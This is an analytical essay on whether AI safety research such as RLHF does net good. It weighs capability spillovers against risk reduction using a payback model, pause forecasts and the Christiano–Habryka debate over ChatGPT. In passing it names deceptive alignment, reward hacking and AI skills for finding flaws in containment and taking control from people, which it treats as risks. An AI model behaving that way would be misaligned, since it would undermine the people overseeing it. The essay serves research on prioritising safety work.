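The commenter disagrees, attributing most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and equating ChatGPT's effect with about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Converting that into days would require knowing how much faster AI advances with an extra $10 billion, and how much of the money would have come later anyway. Christiano replies that people were underestimating language models and would soon have realized it anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He also objects that crediting every important event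 in AI with an effect this large would give a total far greater than all the actual investment. This is a useful check on any estimate of Δ, because the speedups credited to different sources should not add up to more progress than occurred.

The money is hard to measure, as was the land clearing that Searchinger and colleagues added to the biofuel calculation. Leaving it out would amount to assuming that it is zero.

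Forecasting models can also estimate Δ. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used one to examine two measures at Anthropic. In the model, delaying pretraining by six weeks postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because other research continued in the meantime. Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the effect. If Anthropic instead waited 14 days before using each new AI model for AI research, throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development, this would postpone the full automation of AI research by about 2 weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 4 weeks.

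These results concern delays, but speedups may work similarly. A safety technique that saves a company six weeks on one training run might bring dangerous AI only a few days closer, while one that saves two weeks on every new model could bring it several weeks closer. The estimate also depends on which milestone counts as the arrival of dangerous AI, since the 14-day wait delayed one milestone by twice as much as the other.

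An early speedup may also partly cancel out later. Christiano argues that avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang, meaning unused potential for progress that builds up during a delay and can speed up later progress. People would have underestimated AI for longer and then increased their spending more abruptly. If he is right, a technique that brings today's products forward by a month brings dangerous AI forward by less than a month, and Δ should be the smaller number.

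Estimates of Δ and b can also contradict each other. The 2026 forum post *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* examines proposals to make AI better at skills that safety research needs, such as philosophical reasoning. Supporters sometimes say that these skills are easy to improve because companies neglect them, which implies a large b. They also say that any spillover will be small because companies have already made the easy gains in general capabilities, which implies a small Δ. According to the post, it is hard to accept both claims if the skills overlap with general capabilities.

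One researcher who works on such skills replies with an analogy to Ainu, a language with very few speakers. Someone could make AI much better at debating ethics in Ainu without making it much better at debating ethics in English, even though the two tasks overlap heavily. So the two estimates can both be right, depending on how far the training carries over to other tasks, which researchers can test on current models.

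The lag should be easier to estimate because it depends on the team's own plans, but researchers are often too optimistic about these. Christiano planned to finish a version of RLHF for language models in the first half of 2018 and to build a prototype of a more ambitious method by about the end of that year. Both took about 2.5 times as long as he planned. In the invented example, the same error would increase the lag from 2 years to 5 and the payback time from 4.5 years to 7.5.

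Teams also need to decide what counts as the first benefit. OpenAI's first RLHF project on language models finished in 2019, and a follow-up made the technique look ready for use in products. But Christiano's main argument for the work is that it helped researchers study harder alignment problems, and that benefit would come later. Dating the capability gain from the first product and the safety benefit from the first paper would understate how long after the harm the benefit arrives.

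The yearly benefit is probably the hardest input to estimate. Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers' reports to "demonstrate a reduction in total risk", but a better score on a safety test does not translate directly into a lower probability of catastrophe. A researcher could try to connect the two in steps:

1. Choose one way in which AI could cause a catastrophe, and estimate its probability. Suppose it is 2 percent.
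2. Estimate how much of that risk the method would remove by arrival if developers used it. Suppose it is 8 percent of the risk, or 0.16 percentage points.
3. Multiply by the chance that developers would use it. If this is one half, the benefit is 0.08 points.
4. Divide by the years of use. Over 8 years, this gives 0.01 points a year.

Each step requires judgement, and a method that works on today's models may fail on the future models that matter. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* says that RLHF helps a lot with the kind of alignment needed to sell products, but much less with the kind needed to stop a superintelligence from killing everyone. Only the second kind counts towards b.

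The benefit may also change from year to year. Christiano expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are much closer to being dangerous. If so, the early years of use are worth less than the later ones, and assuming a constant b underestimates the payback time for projects that finish early.

To estimate the value of a day, researchers need to know what everyone else would do with the extra time. *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* argues that faster progress takes time from all other safety efforts, including campaigns for a pause and developing technology to verify how countries use their computing power. An estimate of c should include the time these efforts lose but not the project's own lost time, which the shorter T already covers.

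Forecasts of the arrival date change quickly. In 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported that AI had improved at programming over the previous three to five months faster than the group had expected. One of its forecasters had assumed that AI would fully automate coding once it could reliably do tasks that take people 3 years. After seeing a new model from Anthropic, he lowered that task length to 1 year. The arrival of AI able to cause a global catastrophe is also harder to recognise than a programming milestone, so people could disagree about T even after the date has passed.

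Moderate errors in these inputs can change the payback time a great deal:

| Change to the invented example | Payback time (years) |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5 |
| Acceleration is 10 days instead of 5 | 7 |
| Yearly benefit is half as large | 7 |
| Lag is 5 years instead of 2 | 7.5 |
| All three of these changes | 15 |
| Half the acceleration, twice the yearly benefit and half the lag | 1.6 |

### Where the carbon comparison breaks down

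A carbon debt warms the planet until it is repaid, whereas in the safety model most of the harm and benefit come when dangerous AI arrives. If a project brings dangerous AI forward by 5 days and its arrival is still ten years away, the speedup causes no catastrophe before then.

Simple payback suits safety research better than it suits biofuels in one respect. O'Hare and colleagues give extra weight to early emissions, but safety research needs no such weighting if an early speedup and a late one bring arrival forward by the same number of days. The model leaves out harm from weaker AI systems, such as fraud, and a spillover could bring that harm forward too.

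A biofuel with a payback time of 86 years can still break even if growers keep producing it for long enough, but a safety project has to break even by the time dangerous AI arrives. If it hasn't, it has raised the risk at that moment, and later improvements cannot change this. Biofuel producers also have some control over when they stop production, whereas nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive, and the project itself makes it arrive slightly earlier.

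The deadline may be less strict than it is in the model. Dangerous AI might exist for years before it causes a catastrophe or people find a dependable way to control it. Safety methods would keep helping during those years, so counting only their benefit when dangerous AI arrives undervalues them. Extra time before it arrives might also matter less if people could still use the time afterwards well.

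Safety researchers have no agreed unit comparable to the tonnes of CO2 that climate researchers count. Nobody can measure a change of 0.01 percentage points in the probability of something that has never happened. Even the arrival of dangerous AI will produce only one outcome, which would be consistent with many different probabilities. Estimates of the payback time for corn ethanol range from about 26 to 180 years even though carbon can be measured, and estimates for safety research will probably vary more.

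Safety research could also make AI more dangerous without making it arrive any sooner. *The Expertise Problem* warns that better modelling of human feedback could reduce the expertise needed to train AI, so more people could use advanced systems for antisocial purposes. The researcher who made the comparison with Ainu worries more about skills that would help AI take control from people but that companies are not trying to develop, such as finding flaws in the systems meant to contain it. A safety project could have a large effect on these skills because few others work on them. It would be reasonable to add such harms to c × Δ as a separate amount.

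The model already accounts for the severity of a global catastrophe, because it measures both the harm and the benefit as changes in the probability of that event. But the catastrophe might also be impossible to reverse, so a society that overestimates b may get no chance to correct the mistake, whereas a government that misjudges a biofuel can end its subsidy and let some of the forest grow back. This seems a good reason to want payback well before the expected arrival date, especially when the estimates come from the people who hope to do the research.

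### The case for using the model

People who fund or publish safety research already have to decide whether its benefits outweigh its spillovers. The researcher who gave the Ainu example points out that most alignment work has some unwanted side effects, so naming one is not enough to show that a project is a bad idea. Anyone who approves or rejects a project makes assumptions about its acceleration, lag and yearly benefit, even if they don't write them down. The payback formula makes those assumptions easier for others to see and dispute.

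People can agree on the payback time without agreeing on the overall probability of catastrophe, because the payback time depends on the ratio of b to c. In the invented example, a year of use lowers the risk by as much as 2 extra days before arrival would. The project brings arrival forward by 5 days, so it needs 2.5 years of use to make up for them. Someone who thinks catastrophe is ten times as likely might multiply both b and c by ten, and would get the same payback time.

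A rough estimate of Δ may also be enough. With arrival in year 10, the benefit in the example is 0.08 points, so the project does net good as long as it brings dangerous AI forward by less than 16 days (0.08 ÷ 0.005). Two researchers who estimate the acceleration at 2 days and 12 days can therefore both support the project. If one of them instead estimates 40 days, they disagree about whether the project does net good, and they can look for evidence about the size of the acceleration.

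Written estimates would also make it harder to adjust the reasoning to fit a decision already made. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* predicts that people who join AI companies to work on alignment will tend to settle for projects just good enough that they can "tell a positive story" about them to people they know. A team that records its expected lag before starting can compare it with the actual lag and account for the size of the error in its next estimate.

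## How much is extra time before dangerous AI worth?

In the payback model, the harm from bringing dangerous AI forward is the acceleration multiplied by c, the value of an extra day. An extra day lowers the probability of catastrophe only if somebody uses it to make AI safer, so c depends on how much risk remains and how fast people are reducing it. Suppose the probability of catastrophe when dangerous AI arrives is 20 percent, and the world's safety work cuts it by a tenth for each year of delay. One more year then lowers it by 2 percentage points, or about 0.0055 points a day, close to the 0.005 in the invented example. If the risk were 2 percent, or if safety work cut it by only a hundredth each year, a day would be worth a tenth as much.

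### What people could do with the time

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in an essay in September 2026. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes his view that "even an extra year or two" before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says he thinks the odds depend on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that the odds are fixed, as they are when rolling dice, and writes that people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices.

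Amodei opposes stopping altogether, because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he expects AI to bring great benefits, especially in medicine. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and independent evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. The laws would also limit how fast companies can use AI to build better AI, and would govern the pace of frontier AI more generally.

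Anthropic has delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reported this on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to guard its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). A delay used for specific tasks like these seems more likely to reduce risk than one in which everybody waits.

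Lifland replied the next day that a year or two is far too short. His group, the AI Futures Project, thinks that reaching very low risk would take many years of slowdown, even if companies use AI to speed up safety research. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so the two countries would probably have to slow down together. The group would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an agreement with China. If China refused, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing the lead.

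People who disagree sharply about how long to slow down AI could still assign nearly the same harm to a safety project that brings dangerous AI forward by five days. Suppose Amodei is right, and two extra years would halve a risk of 20 percent. Each day is then worth about 0.014 percentage points. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses a risk of 75 percent, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. If 15 years of slowdown would lower that risk to 5 percent, each day is worth about 0.013 percentage points.

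Gan's paper is about the other unknown, the productivity of safety research. In the paper's model, an AI company builds up safety knowledge, which lowers every later AI system's hazard, the chance of catastrophe in a given month if none has happened yet. A regulator promises that the hazard will stay below roughly 1 percent a month and that no stage of development will come more than a year late, since a longer delay would let a rival catch up.

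With inputs based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, the most capable model's hazard would be 57 times the ceiling if nobody did any safety research. To bring it down to the ceiling, safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times. Even if the company used all its computing power for safety, this would take at least 17.2 months at the productivity the scenario assumes. Development can last 30 months at most, so if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no plan can get the hazard down to the ceiling in time.

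The gains are large when safety research is productive enough. One of Gan's policies leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed, even when safety research is only just productive enough for both of the policy's guarantees to hold. But the scenario's estimate of that productivity comes from forecasters' opinions. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard, and the value of an extra day depends on that number.

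### Overhang, and why days differ in value

Christiano's overhang argument implies that slowing AI down gains less than it appears to, because spending on AI would have risen more abruptly later if safety researchers had avoided RLHF. He would much rather transformative AI came from $10 billion training runs than $1 billion ones, presumably because a company already spending heavily has less room for a sudden increase.

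Christiano also expects most of the effective safety work to come late, because systems closer to being dangerous might show reward hacking, where a model finds an unintended way to score well, or deceptive alignment, where it behaves well in training while pursuing some other goal. Researchers with weaker systems have to guess what these problems will look like. Overall, he thinks the overhang and the importance of late safety work cancel most of the benefit of slowing progress by avoiding RLHF.

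In the payback model, an overhang reduces Δ, while c is smaller for days gained or lost early because useful safety work happens late. Lowering both Δ and c to allow for an overhang would count it twice.

Gan's equations can be used to estimate roughly how large an overhang could be. In the scenario, a company's computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling the computing power used for capability research doubles the speed of that research. Without a pause, it takes 18 months to go from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. Suppose the company does no capability research for the first 12 months and then returns to its usual division of computing power. By then it has four times as much computing power, so it makes the same progress in about 11 months. The 12-month pause therefore delays the final milestone by only about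 5 months.

The company could keep the whole year's delay by limiting its capability research afterwards. If it normally uses half its computing power for this research, then after a year's wait it needs only an eighth to repeat the original schedule, month by month, a year late. The rest can go to safety research and customers. How much of a delay lasts therefore depends partly on what companies do when it ends, which a safety researcher who withholds a technique can't control.

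An early delay could even do harm if the catch-up shortens a more valuable period. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a slowdown adds 30 days when each day lowers the risk by 0.002 points, but the catch-up removes 20 days from the final stage, when each day lowers it by 0.01 points. Dangerous AI arrives 10 days later, but the risk is 0.14 points higher, because the extra early days lower it by only 0.06 points while losing the late days raises it by 0.2. Christiano does not go this far, but if something like this were true, an early spillover would sometimes reduce risk.

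He says an extra day was worth little early on. He thinks that making the sudden public interest after ChatGPT arrive a week earlier did no major harm, partly because people were doing so little each week in 2018 to reduce the risk from AI. A day in 2026 is probably worth more. According to Gan, Amodei argues that current models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago.

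An extra day could be worth more when AI is automating AI research. If thousands of AI researchers can do in a day what a human team does in a month, an extra day gives safety research a month's worth of human work, provided that a company assigns them to it. Companies would also be tempted to use them to build the next model. One AI Futures Project proposal is a pause in which a company uses all its computing power to serve customers. Outsiders would gain time, but the company would do no safety research. Gan also studies a version in which the computing power freed by the pause goes to safety.

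Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, builds these differences into a model of when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI). He leaves the term undefined, but it usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The model assumes that safety progress goes through five stages:

| Stage | Length | Safety progress |
|---|---|---|
| Before AGI is ready | Set by technical difficulty and investment | Moderate |
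| Just after it is ready | Weeks to months | Very rapid |
| Next | About a year | Fast |
| Next | Several years | Moderate again |
| After that | Indefinite | Very slow |

The burst comes when researchers can test the actual system and use its abilities in their own work. Progress then slows as they run out of easier problems. Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developers should move quickly towards AGI and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully. Under many combinations of assumptions, the best choice in the model is to reach AGI sooner than would happen by default.

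This would make spillovers before AGI less harmful. If a later pause will remove half of the remaining risk, each day lost beforehand matters half as much. But the speeds in the table are assumptions, and the advice is dangerous if developers follow only its first half. Bostrom points out that the leading developers are only a few months apart, which leaves little time for one of them to pause alone. He also notes that safety tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans when a system fails one.

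The type of delay also matters. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes that companies test each new model for at least 10 days, perhaps rising to 90, before they use it internally for anything else. The rule would let companies train their next model in the meantime, partly because delaying training would create an overhang of better algorithms that they could apply all at once when training resumed.

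### What delay costs

Postponing dangerous AI usually means postponing beneficial AI too. The payback model leaves this out because it counts only the probability of catastrophe.

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how much is lost by delaying advanced technology, if every life that could exist matters. A civilisation that used the energy of other stars could support so many people that each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom still concludes that safety should come first, because galaxies last for billions of years, so a few decades' delay loses a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. He calculates that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. At that rate, a reduction of 0.005 percentage points would justify a delay of 50,000 years, far longer than the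 single day considered in the payback model.

The answer changes on a person-affecting view, which considers the interests of people alive now and gives no weight to creating more people. Bostrom's 2026 paper adopts this view. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He assumes people have 40 years left on average without it, and would have 1,400 with it if their death rate stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Under these assumptions, launching superintelligence immediately gives people longer lives on average than never launching it, unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97 percent.

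The more realistic choice is when to launch. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, p₀ the risk of catastrophe from launching today, and r the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. Then:

best waiting time = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

If the logarithm is zero or negative, the best choice is to launch at once. For an initial risk of 50 percent, the formula gives these results:

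| Yearly fall in the risk | Best waiting time |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years |

Waiting is pointless if safety progress is very slow, and a long wait is unnecessary if it is very fast. Bostrom also finds that people should wait longer if they care less about years of life in the distant future, and for a shorter time if they give priority to people who are old, sick or poor.

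Under his assumptions, when the risk is 20 percent, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by at least 1.9 percentage points, or about 0.0053 points a day. The invented value of 0.005 is slightly lower, so someone who accepted these assumptions would see no harm in a safety project that brought AI forward by five days.

That figure is probably too high for a short delay. In the model, 2.5 percent of people die each year, which gives the right life expectancy but too many early deaths. In reality, 170,000 people die each day, which is only about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year because most people are not yet old. At that rate, a one-day delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, and the hypothetical project's speedup is harmful again.

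Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He objects on his own behalf as well as that of future generations, because he is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. In the forum discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, someone replying to a critic emphasises that the analysis takes only a person-affecting stance, which they would not endorse all things considered.

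Delay might also increase the risk of catastrophe. Gan, following Bostrom, separates two kinds of hazard. State hazard comes from having a dangerous model in the world and grows with each month spent at that level of technology. Step hazard comes from moving to a more capable model and depends only on how far capabilities advance. A slowdown adds months of state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged unless people use the time for safety. At a state hazard of 1 percent a month, a year of waiting carries an 11 percent chance of catastrophe.

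Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a broader case for speed in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). Faster technological development shortens the time humanity spends at each dangerous level of technology. It also makes people richer, and richer societies will give up more for safety, so risk may rise at first and then fall. A later version of the paper (2025) concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high; stopping is not safe if risky technologies already exist.

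This seems to be a good argument against halting all technological progress, but a weaker one for accepting capability spillovers. The 2024 version is about acceleration that affects every sector equally, including the technologies that protect people, while a spillover speeds up AI in particular. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also make exceptions for extreme policy failures and for cases where acceleration itself adds to the risk, and a hurried race to build superintelligence could involve both.

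Some harms of a delay depend on how people bring it about. Bostrom's 2026 paper warns that a pause might move AI development to less scrupulous developers or into the military, and that people who see no benefit from an early pause might refuse a later one. These are reasons to design a moratorium carefully, but they hardly apply to a research team that decides not to publish a technique.

### How a delay to one project affects arrival

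Lifland's median estimate is that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous AI by only 2 to 3 days. Amodei calls the delay very substantial because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which may be true of its commercial cost. Making companies wait before they use each new model for AI research postpones dangerous AI by much more per day of waiting. Amodei's proposed law would initially set this wait at 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

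Lifland measured the delay to the automation of AI research and of nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock ran the AI Futures Project's latest model separately and measured the delay to superintelligence:

| Measure | Milestone | Postponement | Postponement ÷ length of one delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | 0.05–0.07 |
| 14-day wait for each model | Automated AI research | About 2 weeks | About 1 |
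| 14-day wait for each model | Automated white-collar work | About 4 weeks | About 2 |
| 14-day wait for each model | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 2.6 |
| 60–90-day wait for each model | Automated AI research | About 2 months | 0.7–1 |
| 60–90-day wait for each model | Automated white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | About 1.7 |
| 60-day wait for each model | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 126 days | 2.1 |

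Lifland's figures for waiting periods are medians with wide uncertainty. The 60-to-90-day figures rest on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The 14-day figures assume that the wait stays in force the whole time AI is speeding up its own development. All seven rows come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so the rough agreement between the two analyses is not independent confirmation.

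A waiting period has more effect than the pretraining delay because it makes researchers use a slightly older model at every step, and the lost time adds up. Gould and Bostock explain that the total is still modest because the older model is only a little worse. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the extra year or two he hoped for.

Safety researchers could make a large error by assuming that time saved on one project makes dangerous AI arrive sooner by the same amount. Suppose the method in the invented example saves a company 42 days on one training run. If dangerous AI arrived 42 days sooner as a result, the harm would be 0.21 points and the payback time would be 23 years. If speedups work like Lifland's delays, dangerous AI would arrive about 2.5 days sooner, and the payback time would be a little over 3 years.

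The time a method saves on each model can also be an underestimate of how much sooner dangerous AI arrives. A method that lets a company use every new model for research 14 days sooner might bring the arrival date forward by between 14 and 37 days, depending on which milestone counts as dangerous AI. The payback time would then be between 9 and about 20 years, even though the method saves less time on each model than the first method saved on its single training run. These calculations apply only when AI does much of the research. In 2018, people did nearly all of it, so having a model sooner would not have sped up the work on its successor in the same way.

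## Did RLHF do more good than harm?

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the modern form of RLHF in 2017, partly because they worried that AI systems would pursue goals their makers did not intend. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with RLHF, and within two months it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Some safety researchers think the acceleration in AI development that followed outweighs RLHF's benefits for safety. Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work, disagrees. His argument with one critic produced estimates of the acceleration, measured in weeks, that can be used in the payback model.

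### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by rewarding it, for example with points in a game, and adjusting it so that it earns more. Many tasks have no points. Nobody can write a formula for a good summary, although most people can tell which of two summaries is better. RLHF turns such judgments into a reward:

1. The system produces two or more outputs for the same task, and people pick the one they prefer.
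2. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict what people will pick.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the system so that its outputs score highly with the reward model.

The reward model gives each output a score, r. The chance that a person prefers output A to output B depends on the difference between their scores:

chance of preferring A = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If outputs A and B have equal scores, the chance that a person prefers A is 50 percent. If A scores one point more, the chance is 73 percent. Chess ratings work similarly. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the choices people made. The reward model can then score any number of outputs that nobody has looked at, which makes the method affordable.

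Because the reward model only approximates what people want, a language model trained against it may find odd text that scores well but that people dislike. Developers therefore subtract a penalty:

reward = r(output) − β × ln(p ÷ p₀)

Here p is the probability the model now gives the output, p₀ is the probability it gave before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Text that the original model would hardly ever have written needs a much higher score to be worth producing.

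### From backflips to ChatGPT

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) tested the method on Atari games and simulated robots. One robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons of short video clips, which took a person less than an hour. The method could fail when all the feedback came at the start of training. Under that condition, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it kept the same rally going indefinitely.

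Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied RLHF to the language model GPT-2. With only 5,000 human comparisons, the model learned to continue a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and people preferred its continuations to the original model's about 86 percent of the time. It did less well at summarizing articles, mostly copying whole sentences from them even after 60,000 comparisons. The labellers who compared outputs preferred these summaries to human-written ones, perhaps because some of them looked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy.

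In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used larger models and gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback. They compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples written by people. People preferred summaries from an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time. For a supervised model ten times as large, the figure was 43 percent.

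The commercial value of RLHF became clear with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to do what users ask. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Even for the largest InstructGPT, the reinforcement learning took less than 2 percent as much computing as training GPT-3 had. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that companies would get more from aligning the models they had than from training larger ones, at least for the tasks that OpenAI's customers brought. A short online reaction, *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, concluded that "even purely capabilities focused folks should be interested".

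RLHF made InstructGPT easier to use than GPT-3 but didn't add to its knowledge. It at first lowered scores on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, and OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training data back in. This fits Christiano's view that RLHF mainly makes AI more useful and does little for the capabilities that would make it dangerous. If he is right, RLHF speeds up capabilities mostly through the money that useful products attract.

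John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, described the next step in a 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. His team began with GPT-3.5, which had finished training in early 2022, and eventually combined its chat data with the instruction-following data. Chat was easier to teach because labellers had an intuitive sense of how a helpful robot should talk, whereas they had struggled with the vague task of completing a text helpfully.

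### Christiano's defence

Christiano contributed to all four of those papers. In early 2023, shortly after ChatGPT's release, he defended the work against the charge that it had done more harm than good.

He argued that researchers have to build basic methods before they can make much progress on harder problems. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments, so they had little interest in what would go wrong if it worked. The problems he cared about arise later, when people can no longer tell whether an output is good, or when an AI system behaves well only until it is strong enough to resist correction. Several proposed solutions use the same parts as RLHF. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner.

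He expected others to develop RLHF anyway. He also expected safety research to usually account for a small part of total AI progress, because few people do it, they aren't trying to speed AI up, and each extra researcher in a crowded field adds less than the one before.

Christiano guesses that his own work, on early language models as well as RLHF, brought powerful AI closer by a few days. That is not a direct estimate of the effect of RLHF as a technique. He thinks it is more reasonable to criticize safety researchers for helping to train language models at all than for developing RLHF.

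One reader argued to Christiano that his work on RLHF either made no difference, because others would have developed it anyway, or did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano replied that most science makes a difference by getting something done sooner, and that any harm still has to be weighed against the benefits. Both replies seem right, but a head start on RLHF was worth much less if nobody could use it for the harder problems.

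Christiano concedes that this partly happened. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working with a mid-sized version of GPT-3, but they needed models about 100 times larger. He finds this the most convincing argument that his work achieved little, because safety researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods suited to small models.

### How much did ChatGPT speed up AI?

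The critic was Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. He estimated that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because he thought it had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and had raised OpenAI's value. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

Christiano at first found the $10 billion unreasonable and asked how much people were investing in AI altogether. Habryka guessed $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, including large companies' internal spending. He thought the total could vary by about half from year to year, and that about half of this variation depended on which products succeeded. The success of products would then account for $50 billion to $125 billion, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8 to 20 percent of that.

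Christiano had been thinking of a narrower total, but he accepted that ChatGPT might have increased this broader one by 2 to 5 percent. He estimated that a lasting increase of this size would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and a one-year increase by less than a week. A rough calculation gives similar numbers. If investment doubles every year, spending 2 percent more puts it about 10 days ahead of schedule, and spending 5 percent more about 26 days. Progress also depends on things that money can't buy quickly, such as experienced researchers, so the true gain would probably be smaller.

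When he included ChatGPT's other effects, Christiano thought that not releasing it would have delayed AGI by 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He believed the new money was 3 to 5 times as effective as the average dollar spent on AI, because more of it went directly towards AGI. Multiplying 1 or 2 weeks by 3 to 5 gives 3 to 10 weeks. The rest of his estimate came from a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much more intense.

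The total investment is also uncertain. Another participant calculated that if four big companies each invested $50 billion in a year, each would have to hire about 55,000 people, and guessed that the four together invested closer to $50 billion. If the total were smaller, the same $10 billion would be a larger share of it and would speed AI up more.

Christiano's objection that the claimed effects add up to too much also needs a qualification, which he supplied himself. Suppose AI investment typically ends up about $100 billion above or below what people expected. A hundred independent events that each move it up or down by $10 billion would typically produce that difference, since many of them cancel out (√100 × 10 = 100). So one very successful product could change investment by $10 billion. The objection still applies to anyone who claims that GPT-3, ChatGPT, better chips and Microsoft's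 support for OpenAI each increased investment by a large amount, since increases don't cancel out.

Some of the money would have come a little later without ChatGPT. If Christiano is right that GPT-4 would have got people's attention anyway, ChatGPT brought the money forward by only three and a half months, since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Starting an extra $10 billion a year that much earlier adds about $3 billion in total.

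This reasoning applies better to ChatGPT's release than to RLHF. Schulman said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI had also used its instruction-following methods, including RLHF, on the first versions of GPT-4. Without RLHF, GPT-4 would also have been harder to use and might have impressed people less. Christiano's figure of one to four weeks is therefore not necessarily the effect of RLHF, which could be smaller because ChatGPT had other causes, or larger because RLHF was used in other products.

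The publicity also had some benefits. Christiano said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2023 that the world was preparing for AI much faster than it had before ChatGPT, and that governments were better off discussing AI then than a year later. He still guessed that the attention had done slightly more harm than good. Habryka worried that a race between Microsoft and Google would make AI harder to regulate, although another participant thought large companies might welcome rules that smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow.

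### How much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF?

Habryka saw RLHF as nearly the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano thought supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect. He pointed to two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which was trained with supervised learning, and text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. In the comparisons he had seen, text-davinci-003 was better by a real but modest amount.

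That is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models, such as the training data. Also, some people use RLHF to mean only reinforcement learning against a reward model, while others use it to mean any training on people's ratings. OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by training a model to imitate outputs that reviewers had rated highly. If that counts as RLHF, the comparison shows only what the last step of RLHF adds.

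The published experiments favour RLHF more clearly. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a supervised model about 73 percent of the time. But InstructGPT learned from tens of thousands of rankings as well as the example answers that the supervised model received. A fair test would spend the same amount of human effort on both methods. Stiennon and colleagues say they could not afford to collect enough high-quality examples for such a test.

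Schulman's account falls between the two positions. Asked whether outsiders could have made ChatGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3.5, he said they could have got "pretty close" without reinforcement learning. They would have needed several rounds of editing the model's outputs and training it on the corrections, because it is hard to train a model to imitate human writing exactly. He called this process "non-trivial" and said it would look a bit more like reinforcement learning. So a company without RLHF could probably have built a similar chatbot, but with more work and perhaps some months later.

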